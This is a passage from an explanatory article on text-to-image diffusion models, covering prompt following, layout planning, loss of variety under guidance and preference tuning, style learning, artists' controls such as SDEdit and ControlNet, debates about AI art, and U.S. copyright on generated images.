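The middle column has a margin of error of ±11 to 17 points because it is based on 16 kinds of object. All five models follow small numbers, so they should be able to draw seven teapots in a row. Above ten, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still follow the number loosely, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium mostly stop doing so. When asked for thirty objects, FLUX.1-dev typically drew one or two. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image use a language model as their text encoder, which may be why they still follow larger numbers, but they also differ from the others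 in many other ways.

Yue and Vance looked most closely at Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they changed "twelve" to "twenty-five" in the prompt, the picture kept its layout, and the count changed about as much as it would have with entirely new noise, in no consistent direction. The text encoder wasn't the cause, since the researchers could recover the order of the large numbers from its output. The number word also had an effect in the first denoising steps, but it didn't move the count toward the requested number.

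They then supplied the count as a picture, by starting the denoising from a noisy grid with the right number of copies of the requested object. People found the right count in 59 percent of the results, against 4 percent when only the prompt gave the number. When the prompt named a different number, the model kept the grid's number. When the prompt named a different object, the model repainted the grid as that object. So this model can paint the right number of objects when it is given their positions, but it rarely works out those positions from a number in the prompt.

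### Planning the layout first

One remedy is to have the system decide where objects go before it draws them. ATLAS, a Tencent system described in *Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first writes out its reasoning about the prompt, then lists the objects with the corners of a box for each, and finally denoises an image using the prompt, reasoning and boxes as input. For "six apples are lying on the ground. Only two apples are green", it infers that the other four need another color and gives each apple its own box. Liu and colleagues also rewarded the model during training when the objects it drew fell within their boxes.

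The researchers tested ATLAS on 500 prompts with complex spatial relations, using an AI model as the judge. The larger version of ATLAS scored 91.2, while Hunyuan Image 3.0, the model they built it from, scored 69.4. Hunyuan's own thinking mode, which reasons in text without laying out boxes, scored 68.8. The boxes seem to matter more than the reasoning, although ATLAS also had extra training on 5 million examples, which could explain some of the gain. Reasoning did improve the boxes. Without it, layout accuracy fell from 54.7 to 34.6 in a smaller version of ATLAS and from 84.3 to 78.8 in the larger one.

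Nano Banana Pro scored 95.3 on the same prompts without ATLAS. Google doesn't publish how it works, so it may plan similarly. OpenAI's Images 2.0 plans in its thinking mode, which only paying subscribers could use at launch, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. Two people who type the same prompt into ChatGPT may therefore get quite different results.

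### Checking the picture and trying again

Another remedy is to check the picture and correct it. Wang and colleagues built a system called GenRevisit, in which a small vision-language model directs a separate image model. The vision-language model turns the prompt into a checklist, has the image model draw a first version, and checks the picture against each item. It then decides whether to start over, edit or stop. If an edit breaks something that was right before, it can return to an earlier version and edit that instead. The system can make at most five pictures per prompt, and made 2.6 on average.

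The image model Qwen-Image-2512 scored 29.0 on GenEval 2 by itself, 49.7 with an untrained director, and 84.3 with a trained one. On the original GenEval, it scored 74 percent by itself and 98.4 percent with the trained director.

The 84.3 probably overstates the system's ability, because Wang and colleagues trained the director on prompts from GenEval 2's training set, and the system picks its final picture using the same kind of score as the benchmark. But it also beat the other systems they listed on a third benchmark, GenEval++, so the improvement isn't confined to one test.

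Even after all its checking and editing, GenRevisit scored 54 on verbs, compared with 97 on attributes and 90 on counts. This fits the controlled experiments, where elements that only had to appear together were easier to draw than elements that had to interact. A system like this should draw a heron standing beside a teapot quite reliably, but a heron pouring from the teapot less reliably.

### Pictures drawn by code

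Hu and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, without an image network. Each wrote a web page whose code draws the picture from shapes. Astra got 40.5 on the strict score and Sol 37.5, both above every dedicated image model. Code can draw exactly 35 bottle caps as easily as three, and can draw a line at exactly the stated angle. Astra scored more than twice as high as Nano Banana Pro on quantity and precision, and on spatial and 3D reasoning, where rewriting the prompt had made no difference. Both language models could also search the web, which probably helped with world knowledge.

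An AI judge rated the looks of the pictures drawn with code 4.6 out of 10, below GPT-Image-2.5 at 5.5 and Nano Banana Pro at 5.1. Seedream 5.0 Pro, a normal image model, also got 4.6. People might already prefer code for a diagram, but not for a watercolor heron.

Combining the two approaches looks promising. Wang and colleagues list a code-driven system, GenClaw, which raised the GenEval++ score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image from 77.5 to 87.9.

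### Models released since the test

*GenOlympiad* covers models up to September 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since announced updates. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, promises faster generation and more precise editing, and reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. In the same month, Google upgraded its image editor, Google Pics, to Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for more accurate edits*, writes that the new version is less likely to make unrequested edits. On December 8, Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, announced another Google model, with transparent backgrounds and characters that stay consistent over several rounds of editing.

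These are the companies' own descriptions, and Hu and colleagues' scores don't cover any of the three. But the companies are working on some of the faults that the illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt listed as reasons to hire a person, such as characters whose looks change between images and edits that go wrong.

### Obedience and originality

All these tests measure whether a picture contains what the prompt specified. Hu and colleagues chose requirements that a viewer can verify, such as counts, and left out subjective ones such as style. Following the prompt matters a great deal to a client with a brief, but it is only part of originality. A picture of a heron pouring tea would get the same score whether the bird stood stiffly in the middle or the arrangement was surprising and beautiful.

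People's preferences also depend on more than how closely a picture follows the prompt. On the Image Arena leaderboard, where people choose between pairs of pictures, GPT-Image-2 debuted in first place in April, 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2. That was the largest lead the site had recorded, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. But on *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 and Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4.

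Some tests penalize invented details. The picture of the horse, the astronaut and the pelican also has a police car in pursuit, a falling slice of pizza and a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". Willison confirmed that the prompt mentioned none of them. The sign is arguably the funniest part of the picture, but the marking scheme that Abdoli and colleagues used deducts points for a sign or vehicle that nobody requested.

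## New styles, and the sameness of unguided output

The experiments on circles left open whether a model can produce a style absent from its training set. Suppose someone trained a diffusion model on every surviving picture made before 1900, and nothing later. Could it produce something like Cubism if asked? Picasso and Braque developed that style from about 1907. It breaks a subject into flat facets and shows several sides of it at once.

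### What would count as inventing Cubism

RealClearScience's *Could Artificial Intelligence Have Invented Cubism?* (2023) argues that a system that "mines the past" can only produce pastiche. It compares this to physics, claiming that no machine could have extracted relativity or quantum mechanics from everything written before 1900, because both contradicted the central assumptions of the time.

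The comparison is weaker than it looks. A picture can break a rule by accident, as when Kamb and Ganguli's formula turned two blank training pictures into stripes. Much of what the Cubists built on, including most of Cézanne's paintings, also existed before 1900. Making odd pictures is much easier than producing one odd style consistently and recognizing that it is worth keeping.

In a fair test, the text encoder must not have learned about Picasso from later books or pictures. The prompt must not describe the look, since "a guitar in flat facets, seen from several sides at once" already contains the idea. The model must also produce a portrait and a heron in the same style as the guitar. The judge can't search a million outputs for one that resembles a Braque, because then the judge, rather than the model, would be inventing the style.

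Passing this test might not amount to inventing a style. *Style-Aware Generative Models*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, notes that image generators can already represent almost any image, and so in a trivial sense any style. But a style also has a history, with techniques, rivalries and artists who take it up. The essay proposes cutting off the data at a date such as 1850 and asking whether Impressionism or Cubism was more surprising, which would be more informative than a yes or no.

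Nobody seems to have run either version. *Context-aware Multimodal AI Reveals Hidden Pathways in Five Centuries of Art Evolution* (2025) used Stable Diffusion to add context from later periods to historical paintings, and the results followed the course that Western art took. But Stable Diffusion's training set included later art, so this can't show that the model would have followed that course without having seen it.

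### A model trained on photographs

The closest experiment tested whether a model needs to have seen art before it can pick up an artist's style. For *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) started with a large collection of photographs and removed those whose captions or contents suggested art, which left 9.11 million. In random samples of 10,000, they found 315 images containing artwork before filtering and 71 afterward, mostly sculptures and logos. They trained the image network from scratch on the remaining images and used a text encoder trained only on text, so the encoder might have processed the word "Cubism" but had not been trained on any Cubist paintings.

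They then chose 17 painters and collected 9 to 50 paintings by each. For each painter they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that ties the painter's style to a made-up word in the prompt. The training pushed the model to match the paintings and to keep its output unchanged when the made-up word was absent. Without the second part, the style score fell by half.

The researchers asked 42 people which of two pictures better matched a painter's style. People chose pictures from the photograph-trained model with its adapter 76.2 percent of the time over those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the painter's name. They chose them only 31.5 percent of the time over pictures from StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture, running on Stable Diffusion. When the researchers ran StyleAligned on the photograph-trained model instead, its style score fell from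 0.47 to 0.22. So prior training on art helps, but a model can learn a style without it.

Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He said that people who knew his work would mistake some of the pictures for his, and called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time". He found the layouts weak compared with his own carefully planned ones, but saw some originality in the pictures.

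The model got the style from the paintings it was given, so the experiment doesn't show a model inventing one. The researchers also used textual inversion, which searches for a prompt without changing the model's weights, to try to make the photograph-trained model produce images in van Gogh's style. The search failed, although it worked on Stable Diffusion. This test covered only one painter and one search method, but the results suggest that a pre-1900 model could learn Cubism from about twenty Cubist paintings and would be unlikely to produce it from a prompt.

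This is bad news for illustrators who want to withhold consent. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, keeping an illustrator's work out of the training set does little to protect the style if anyone with a couple of dozen pictures can add it later.

Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, came closer to invention, though not with a text-to-image diffusion model. Using their own photographs, they trained one network to paint a photograph with a simulated brush and a limited set of actions, and a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. The first network had no example paintings to copy, so its style came from the limits of the brush and the need to keep the subject recoverable. In a second method, the user chose another photograph, whose texture changed the look further.

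People still chose the brush, the limits and the goal. Elgammal and colleagues also got unfamiliar looks by changing the goal of training to penalize recognizable styles. Both results suggest that a network can depart from the styles it knows when someone designs its training for that purpose. Neither comes near the transformational creativity that Boden saw in Schoenberg, and Abrahamsen and Yao don't claim to match an artist's sense of what looks good.

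### What a model can draw and what it draws unasked

The best-known style from an image generator may have been an accident. *Style-Aware Generative Models* attributes "Shrimp Jesus", the notorious look of early AI slop, to OpenAI's DALL·E 3. According to the paper, a faulty round of training on people's preferences narrowed the model's output to one look, which people later named.

If so, a style appeared because the model had become less varied. A model's ability to produce an unusual picture is therefore separate from how often it does so unprompted, and improving the first can reduce the second. *DIMCIM* (2025) measures both. Its "Does-It" score measures how evenly a model varies its pictures when the prompt is vague, such as "a dog", and its "Can-It" score measures whether a particular attribute appears when the prompt asks for it. Larger models, such as FLUX.1-dev, did better on Can-It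 and worse on Does-It. Stronger guidance had the same effect.

### Why the defaults are narrow

Guidance with strength w roughly changes the chance of each picture to

chance of a picture ∝ how common such pictures are × (how well the caption fits)ʷ

Suppose that 80 percent of heron pictures show the bird from the side, and that 90 percent of those have the word "heron" in the caption. The other 20 percent show it from above, hunched into a gray lump, and only 60 percent of those have the word. At w = 1, about 14 percent of the outputs for "heron" would show the view from above. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, about 1 percent would. (The numbers are invented.)

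Real samplers follow this formula only approximately. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), guidance in the early steps suppresses the less common kinds of picture, and guidance in the late steps reduces the variation within each kind that remains. The researchers recommend using less guidance in the early and late steps and more in the middle.

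Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured the loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model generated 32 pictures for each of 398 prompts. Each set of 32 received a Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different pictures the set amounts to, from 1 (all the same) to 32. The average score was 4.86 at guidance 4.5 and 4.28 at guidance 7. Even with the milder guidance, most of the 32 pictures were near repeats by this measure.

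Tuning reduces variety further. After the main training, many developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model draws pictures, another program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Bhatnagar tested a version tuned to get objects, colors, counts and positions right, and its 32 pictures amounted to only 3.08 different ones. Sets of eight correct pictures also became less varied, so the tuning did more than remove mistakes. But people judged one picture from the tuned model correct for 79 percent of the prompts, compared with 58 percent for the untuned model.

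When the score represents human taste, the effect can be drastic. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer, then tested it on 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, styles, layouts or tones. In the table, lower is better for faces and higher is better for the rest.

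| Model | Sameness of faces | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of tones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Tuned with the researchers' correction | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Tuning with Flow-GRPO cut the model's range of styles by three quarters. The prompts named specific styles, so the tuning had damaged the model's ability to draw them on request as well as its default output.

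Chen and colleagues attribute the sameness to the scoring program's bias toward certain styles. In one example, the prompt was for a minimalist image, but the model drew something oily and overworked, which the program scored highly and a person did not. Their correction estimates this bias and adjusts the scores before tuning. With it, the model produced more varied images than before tuning, though on a benchmark they designed themselves. The correction also slightly lowered the model's GenEval score for following simple prompts, from 0.663 to 0.636.

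Captions are a third cause of sameness. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open training set, reports that the original web captions sometimes miss the picture's content entirely. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) tested a milder fault by training video models on captions that were complete except for one property, such as size or color. The training videos varied in that property, but each model settled on its own default. Web captions rarely mention viewpoint, cropping or empty space, so image models may acquire a default layout in the same way.

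Better captions don't necessarily fix this sameness. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer models need very detailed prompts to produce pictures varied and realistic enough for training other networks. A user who types five words may therefore get less variety from a newer model than from an older one.

The defaults also differ between companies. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that four leading open models, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, can be told apart by their visual habits, though the experiment couldn't determine which part of each system causes them.

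For editorial illustration, repeated ideas may be a bigger problem than a repeated look. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) checks for repeated ideas by having a vision-language model describe the visual metaphor in each picture of an abstract concept. Eight pictures of "patience" might differ in color, setting and technique but all show an hourglass. Such a set could get a high Vendi score for variety even though it gives an art director only one idea.

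### Describing and redrawing a hundred times

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when image generation runs without human intervention. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described it in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and the loop ran for 100 rounds. They chose 100 very different starting prompts and ran each at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's descriptions, for 700 runs in total.

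One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The researchers grouped the final descriptions from all 700 runs and found 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. They call these pictures "visual elevator music".

The figure of 12 is approximate. Some clusters are broad (one is sports and action), and the same method found between 14 and 20 clusters when the researchers analyzed each level of randomness separately. LLaVA's instructions also asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged the storms. Still, the endpoints had much more in common than the starting prompts did.

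The loop also compounds small losses. If nine in ten unusual features survived each round, only 12 percent would survive 20 rounds. A weak preference for the typical, hardly noticeable in one picture, could therefore have a large effect over many rounds.

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 pairings of four image generators and four describers, and again got clusters of generic pictures. The choice of describer explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2 percent. The result may therefore be better evidence about the describers, which are vision-language models, than about diffusion. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze said the main cause is probably the training data, which reflects "what we take pictures of". In runs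 of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched abruptly, but only to another generic motif.

Commercial systems also pass work between language and image models. But GenRevisit, for example, checks every new picture against the user's original prompt. Hintze's loop had no such check, so GenRevisit should drift much less.

### Getting variety back

Variety can come back without retraining the image model, though usually at some cost. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) does it by choosing the starting noise more carefully, which raised variety on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at every guidance setting from 3.5 to 7.5. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, compared three other approaches:

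- *Group inference* starts 128 pictures and gradually discards all but a small set that fits the prompt and differs from one another.
- *CADS* adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation.
- *T-DIG* asks the user what should vary, such as "camera angle" or "dog breeds", and a trained language model writes a different prompt for each picture.

These results are for Qwen-Image. Variety here means variety in whatever the user asked to vary, and the preference score predicts how much people will like a picture.

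| Method | Variety compared with ordinary sampling | Change in match to the prompt | Preference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 1.0 times | | 11.55 |
| Group inference | 1.4 times | −0.4% | 11.43 |
| CADS | 2.4 times | −9.1% | 8.76 |
| T-DIG | 3.1 times | −3.3% | 10.84 |

Group inference loses almost no quality but needs up to 22 times the computing. On average over four open models, T-DIG gave 2.3 times the variety with less than a 2 percent loss in prompt match. It had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it was the only method given instructions on what to vary.

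The fall in preference scores may overstate the loss of quality. Chen and colleagues found that an earlier scoring program favored glossy, typical pictures. If the programs that produced these scores do too, they will rate some pictures lower simply for being unusual.

Another option is to skip the tuning and choose among more pictures. Bhatnagar found that when prompts didn't specify positions, up to three pictures from the untuned model included a correct one about as often as a single picture from the tuned model was correct. When prompts did specify positions, eight untuned pictures included a correct one only 52 percent of the time, while one tuned picture was correct 92 percent of the time. The untuned model might suit an illustrator looking for ideas, but not a client who wants objects in specific positions.

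T-DIG also works on closed products. On OpenAI's GPT Image 2, it produced about 40 percent more variety than asking GPT-5.5 to write varied prompts, so GPT Image 2 can produce a wider range of pictures than it does by default. T-DIG can also suggest what to vary after a vision-language model has analyzed the first pictures. But T-DIG changes only the prompts, not the image model, so it presumably couldn't have made Ren and colleagues' photograph-trained model produce pictures in van Gogh's style.

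## What the artist contributes when working with an image model

In most of those tests, someone typed a prompt, which leaves nearly everything to the model, and accepted the result. An illustrator can control much more, up to supplying a detailed drawing that the model only renders.

### Prompts, selection and reference images

A prompt mostly determines a picture's subject and general look, leaving many details open. In an example from *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt of nearly fifty words for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini determined the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression. The image lacked the finely detailed wood the prompt requested and included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt hadn't requested. When the Office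 ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

Choosing among outputs gives the user a little more control. Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and its "variations" feature makes four more that resemble whichever one the user picks. Repeating this can change the picture a great deal, but the user can only choose from what the model generates.

Reference images can convey things that are hard to put into words, such as the face of a recurring character. One common method, IP-Adapter, turns the reference into vectors and adds a second cross-attention so that the network can use them alongside the prompt. The reference mainly affects how things look, while the model still determines most of the layout.

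### Repainting a region

To repaint part of a picture, the artist marks a region and describes what should go there. A program can do this with an ordinary diffusion model. After each denoising step, it keeps the network's work inside the region and replaces everything outside with the original picture, noised to the same level:

picture = mask × network's version + (1 − mask) × noised original

The mask is 1 inside the region being generated and 0 outside. Because the network's input includes the surroundings at every step, the new part tends to match them in light and perspective. When the noise reaches zero, the surroundings match the original image.

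Midjourney's Vary Region tool regenerates a selected part of an image. In its guide's example, the user selects an area of a lithograph of a trail through a meadow and asks for a stream instead. An illustrator whose heron holds the teapot by the lid could regenerate the beak and handle until the grip looked right, without changing the rest of the picture. The artist is still choosing among options the model generates, but decides which areas to change and when to stop.

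### Starting from a sketch

An artist can also supply the layout. Meng, He and colleagues described a simple way to do this in *SDEdit* (2021):

1. The artist paints the scene in rough patches of color, such as a gray-blue heron on the left and a brown teapot at the lower right.
2. The program adds noise to the sketch up to a middle level, using the same formula as in training.
3. The network removes the noise from there, guided by the prompt, as if it had reached that point by itself.

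A diffusion model normally settles the layout in the early steps. If it starts instead from an artist's picture with noise added, it skips those steps, so the layout comes from the artist.

The sketch survives because noise hides small things sooner than large ones. The table uses the 1,000 noise levels of Ho and colleagues' original model. Its last two columns compare the strength of a black mark on mid-gray with the strength of the noise. Averaged over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the noise is 20 times weaker because the random errors mostly cancel out.

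| Level where denoising starts | Weight of the sketch | Weight of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio, one pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio, 20×20 patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 800 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

At noise level 200, even single pixels of the sketch show through, so the result keeps its crude look. At 400 or 600, the noise covers the brushwork but not the broad shapes. At 800, it mostly hides the heron's body, so the model may put a heron anywhere. Meng and colleagues got their best results by starting roughly 30 to 60 percent of the way to pure noise. Many programs let the user set this starting point with a slider named "strength".

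The method suits artists who block in color better than those who draw in line. At a middle noise level, the noise hides a thin pen line but not the large white areas around it, so the model may well produce a mostly white picture with a heron that doesn't follow the artist's lines.

### Edges, poses and depth

Artists who make line drawings can use ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). ControlNet takes an extra picture that specifies structure, such as a line drawing, a stick figure in a particular pose, or a map of how far away each part of the scene is.

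ControlNet leaves the original network alone and trains a copy of part of it to read the structural picture. Each copied block feeds into the original through connecting layers, Z₁ and Z₂:

output = original block(x) + Z₂(copied block(x + Z₁(structure)))

Both connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so at the start of training the second term is zero and the model produces the same images as before. Training then adds the influence of the structure gradually, which preserves what the model has already learned. The training examples are easy to make, because a program can extract the edges or the depth from any existing picture. Zhang and colleagues found that the method worked with fewer than 50,000 examples.

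SDEdit adds noise to the drawing and uses it only as a starting point. ControlNet gives the model the clean drawing at every denoising step, so even a thin line can survive in the final image. An illustrator can draw the curve of the heron's neck, the tilt of the teapot and the gap between beak and handle, and the model fills in feathers, glaze and light. This helps because current models struggle to follow prompts that specify viewpoints or subjects that interact.

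### Training on one's own drawings

Of these controls, only a reference image can give the model the artist's own style, and only loosely. To get closer, the artist can train the model further on their own pictures, usually with an adapter of the kind Ren and colleagues used. The most common adapter, LoRA, leaves the network's large tables of weights unchanged and adds a correction that is the product of two thin tables. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, while two thin tables of 1,000 by 8 have only 16,000 between them, which helps explain why a few dozen pictures can be enough.

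Fine-tuning gives the strongest control over how a picture looks, but the painter Alan Kenny's complaint about weak layouts suggests that it isn't the strongest control over where things are placed. An illustrator who wants to control both would combine a fine-tuned adapter with a drawing of the layout.

### Sketching and commenting in ChatGPT

Until recently, most of these controls required specialized software. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI added simpler versions to ChatGPT along with its Images 2.5 model. Typing "@Sketch" opens a drawing space, and the model uses the drawing as a guide for the picture. OpenAI suggests using it for the layout of a room or the outline of an outfit. OpenAI hasn't explained how the feature works, so it may not resemble SDEdit or ControlNet.

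Users can also edit a picture by placing comments on it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, a user clicks on something and types "remove this" or "change this to blue", and the model makes the change. Each edit is saved as a separate file, so it is easy to go back to an earlier version. OpenAI says the model is better than its predecessor at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier edits intact in a long conversation.

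The model still adds many details that the prompt doesn't specify. Willison gave it a line chart and asked it to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". It added a raccoon in glasses and a lab coat, holding a clipboard. It also added a desk, a mug with OpenAI's logo and three books with titles on their spines.

Adele Li, who leads OpenAI's image products, told Axios (*Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, 2026) that the sketch tool and a set of new templates are meant to keep people from being "a passive force". She also said she didn't want to be able to recognize ChatGPT's pictures in the world. The templates seem likely to make them easier to recognize, since many people will start from the same designs.

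### Counting the choices

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, an essay for The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) makes a well-known argument that prompting isn't enough. He proposes that art "is something that results from making a lot of choices". By his rough count, a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, but only about a hundred in a hundred-word prompt. He argues that the program has to make the rest, either by averaging other people's choices, which is bland, or by imitating a particular artist, which is derivative. He thinks the same applies to pictures, although a painter's choices are harder to count.

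Chiang expected people to object that a camera also does most of the work. He replied that photography turned out to offer a vast number of choices, which is why a professional's photographs look different from an amateur's. He did not think a text prompt of a few hundred words offered as many choices.

Chiang conceded that if a program let someone enter tens of thousands of words over many sessions to control a picture in fine detail, that person could "still deserve to be called an artist". His example was the film director Bennett Miller, who used DALL·E 2 to generate more than 100,000 images and exhibited twenty. Chiang doubted that companies would build such programs for people like Miller, because they are selling a way to make pictures with little effort.

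Selection alone adds little to the number of choices an artist makes. Picking one picture out of 5,000, which is Miller's ratio, carries as much information as answering about 12 yes-or-no questions, since 12 such questions can distinguish 4,096 pictures. Miller's claim to have made many choices rests mostly on his detailed prompts and the repeated revisions he requested.

The controls described above weaken Chiang's argument against image models in general, but not his argument against plain prompting. He imagined a text-only version of Photoshop, but an artist can also draw, paint and mark regions. An illustrator who supplies a full line drawing and repaints thirty areas has made many decisions that no prompt could contain. Chiang would still object, because he thinks artistry lies in the connection between large choices and small ones. If the model decides every brushstroke, the illustrator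 has made only the large choices.

He also seems to think that technology matters more in some arts than in others. In an interview for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said that writing needs almost no equipment, whereas a film's budget determines what is possible. Illustration is somewhere in between. A model might let one person attempt an animated book that used to need a studio, which would give that person more choices to make.

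Chiang says a work can resemble earlier art and still be new, because a particular person is saying it to someone at a particular time. His case therefore doesn't depend on models being unoriginal. By his standard, even a flawless and unprecedented picture of a heron pouring tea would not be art if nobody had meant anything by it. Critics such as Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, answer that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. Neither position settles whom an art director should hire for an illustration.

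### Why a generated layout is hard to revise

In Adobe's *You can't describe your way to great design*, a designer who has spent fifteen years building the company's tools divides current AI products into two kinds. Some produce layouts with layers that the user can move, but the results are safe and conventional. Others, such as Flux, Nano Banana and Adobe's own Firefly, can produce surprising compositions, but these are "sealed". Each picture is a single flat layer of pixels, so the designer can't move one object separately from the rest.

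The designer doesn't think being able to request changes solves this. A designer working by hand might lay a paper texture over a portrait, fade it, see that it's wrong and try something else within seconds. With a model, they have to describe each experiment in words and wait, which the designer calls "a command line with better marketing". Some agencies get around the problem by connecting many small steps (cutting out objects, relighting them, changing the style) in a program called ComfyUI, then hiring a technologist to make the result repeatable.

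Adobe sells the kind of canvas that the essay recommends, so it has a reason to find chat inadequate. Sketch and comments on a picture address part of the complaint, because they let people draw and point. But they don't split the picture into layers, and the user still has to wait for each change.

Joel Simon, an artist who built the image-making site Artbreeder, doubts that more controls would make image models more expressive. In *Beyond Slop*, he writes that submarines and tractors have many controls but are not expressive. He thinks the problem is that the user specifies an image and the machine delivers it, whereas artists usually find out what they are making while they make it. On this view, a style is a way of working. Jackson Pollock's style came from dripping paint onto a canvas on the floor, and choosing a style from a model's range does not reproduce that process.

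Simon's tools are a partial test of his view. Artbreeder originally let people breed pictures by generating "children" from one or by mixing two. Users found strange hybrids and landscapes that nobody would have thought to prompt for, and several artists developed distinct styles there. So selection can lead to unexpected pictures when each choice builds on the one before. But once the site became popular and added portrait models, most people used it to imitate existing characters. His newer program, ProsePainter2, lets users mix "paints" from words and repaint a picture repeatedly. He thinks Chiang is right about current AI but not about what AI could become.

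### Experiments with artists and designers

If these arguments are right, people who work with a model will produce more pictures but not necessarily more original ones. Three studies provide evidence on this.

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. They followed artists before and after they adopted text-to-image tools, and compared them with artists who hadn't. Adopters' output rose by 25 percent, and their works' favorites per view rose by 50 percent.

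Zhou and Lee measured how much each work differed from earlier ones in subject matter and in visual features. After artists adopted AI, the average novelty of their subjects fell, but the novelty of their most unusual subjects rose. Visual novelty fell both on average and at its peak, so their pictures looked more alike. That fits the narrowing effect of guidance and of tuning models on people's preferences.

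Peak novelty may have risen partly because artists made more pictures. If each picture's novelty were a random number from 0 to 100, the best of four would average 80 and the best of five would average 83, even if the artist were no more inventive. The study also wasn't a randomized experiment, and artists who chose to adopt AI may have been changing in other ways. Still, it found that artists who explored more novel ideas with AI got better responses from their peers, regardless of how original they had been before. Zhou and Lee conclude that coming up with ideas and filtering the outputs are the skills that matter.

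In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier stage of the work, coming up with ideas. They showed 60 people an example of a chatbot's avatar and asked them to sketch ideas for their own. Participants were randomly assigned to work without help, with Google Images or with Midjourney. Those using Midjourney had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those without help. They also stuck more closely to the example, a tendency called design fixation.

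The likely reason is that people write prompts based on what they already have in mind. If they are shown a robot with a round head, they ask for robots, and the model supplies polished ones. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think much depended on how participants wrote their prompts and used the results. The experiment used one short task and an early version of the technology, and it measured initial ideas, not finished work. The result still gives illustrators a reason to sketch before they open the image generator.

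Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) compared people with a model directly in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human and AI Gap in Visual Creativity*. They collected pictures from visual artists, from people who weren't artists, and from an image model that worked either with substantial human input or mostly by itself. When 255 people rated the pictures for creativity, the order was:

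1. Visual artists
2. People who weren't artists
3. The model with substantial human input
4. The model working mostly by itself

Human guidance brought the model close to the level of the non-artists. GPT-4o rated the same pictures very differently from the human raters, so studies that use an AI judge to measure creativity may not reflect what human viewers think.

This is the clearest evidence that the person's contribution improves the picture. It doesn't show that an untrained person with a model can match an artist. The study didn't test the best combination, a trained artist using a sketch and an adapter. It also tested only one image model, and newer ones follow instructions much better.

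### Copyright and human authorship

Copyright in the United States also depends on how much of a picture a person decided. In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the result. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The Office treats a prompt as a set of ideas, with the model determining how they are expressed.

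| What the person does | What U.S. copyright covers, according to the Office |
| --- | --- |
| Writes prompts, however long or often revised | Nothing in the output |
| Picks one output from many | Nothing in the output |
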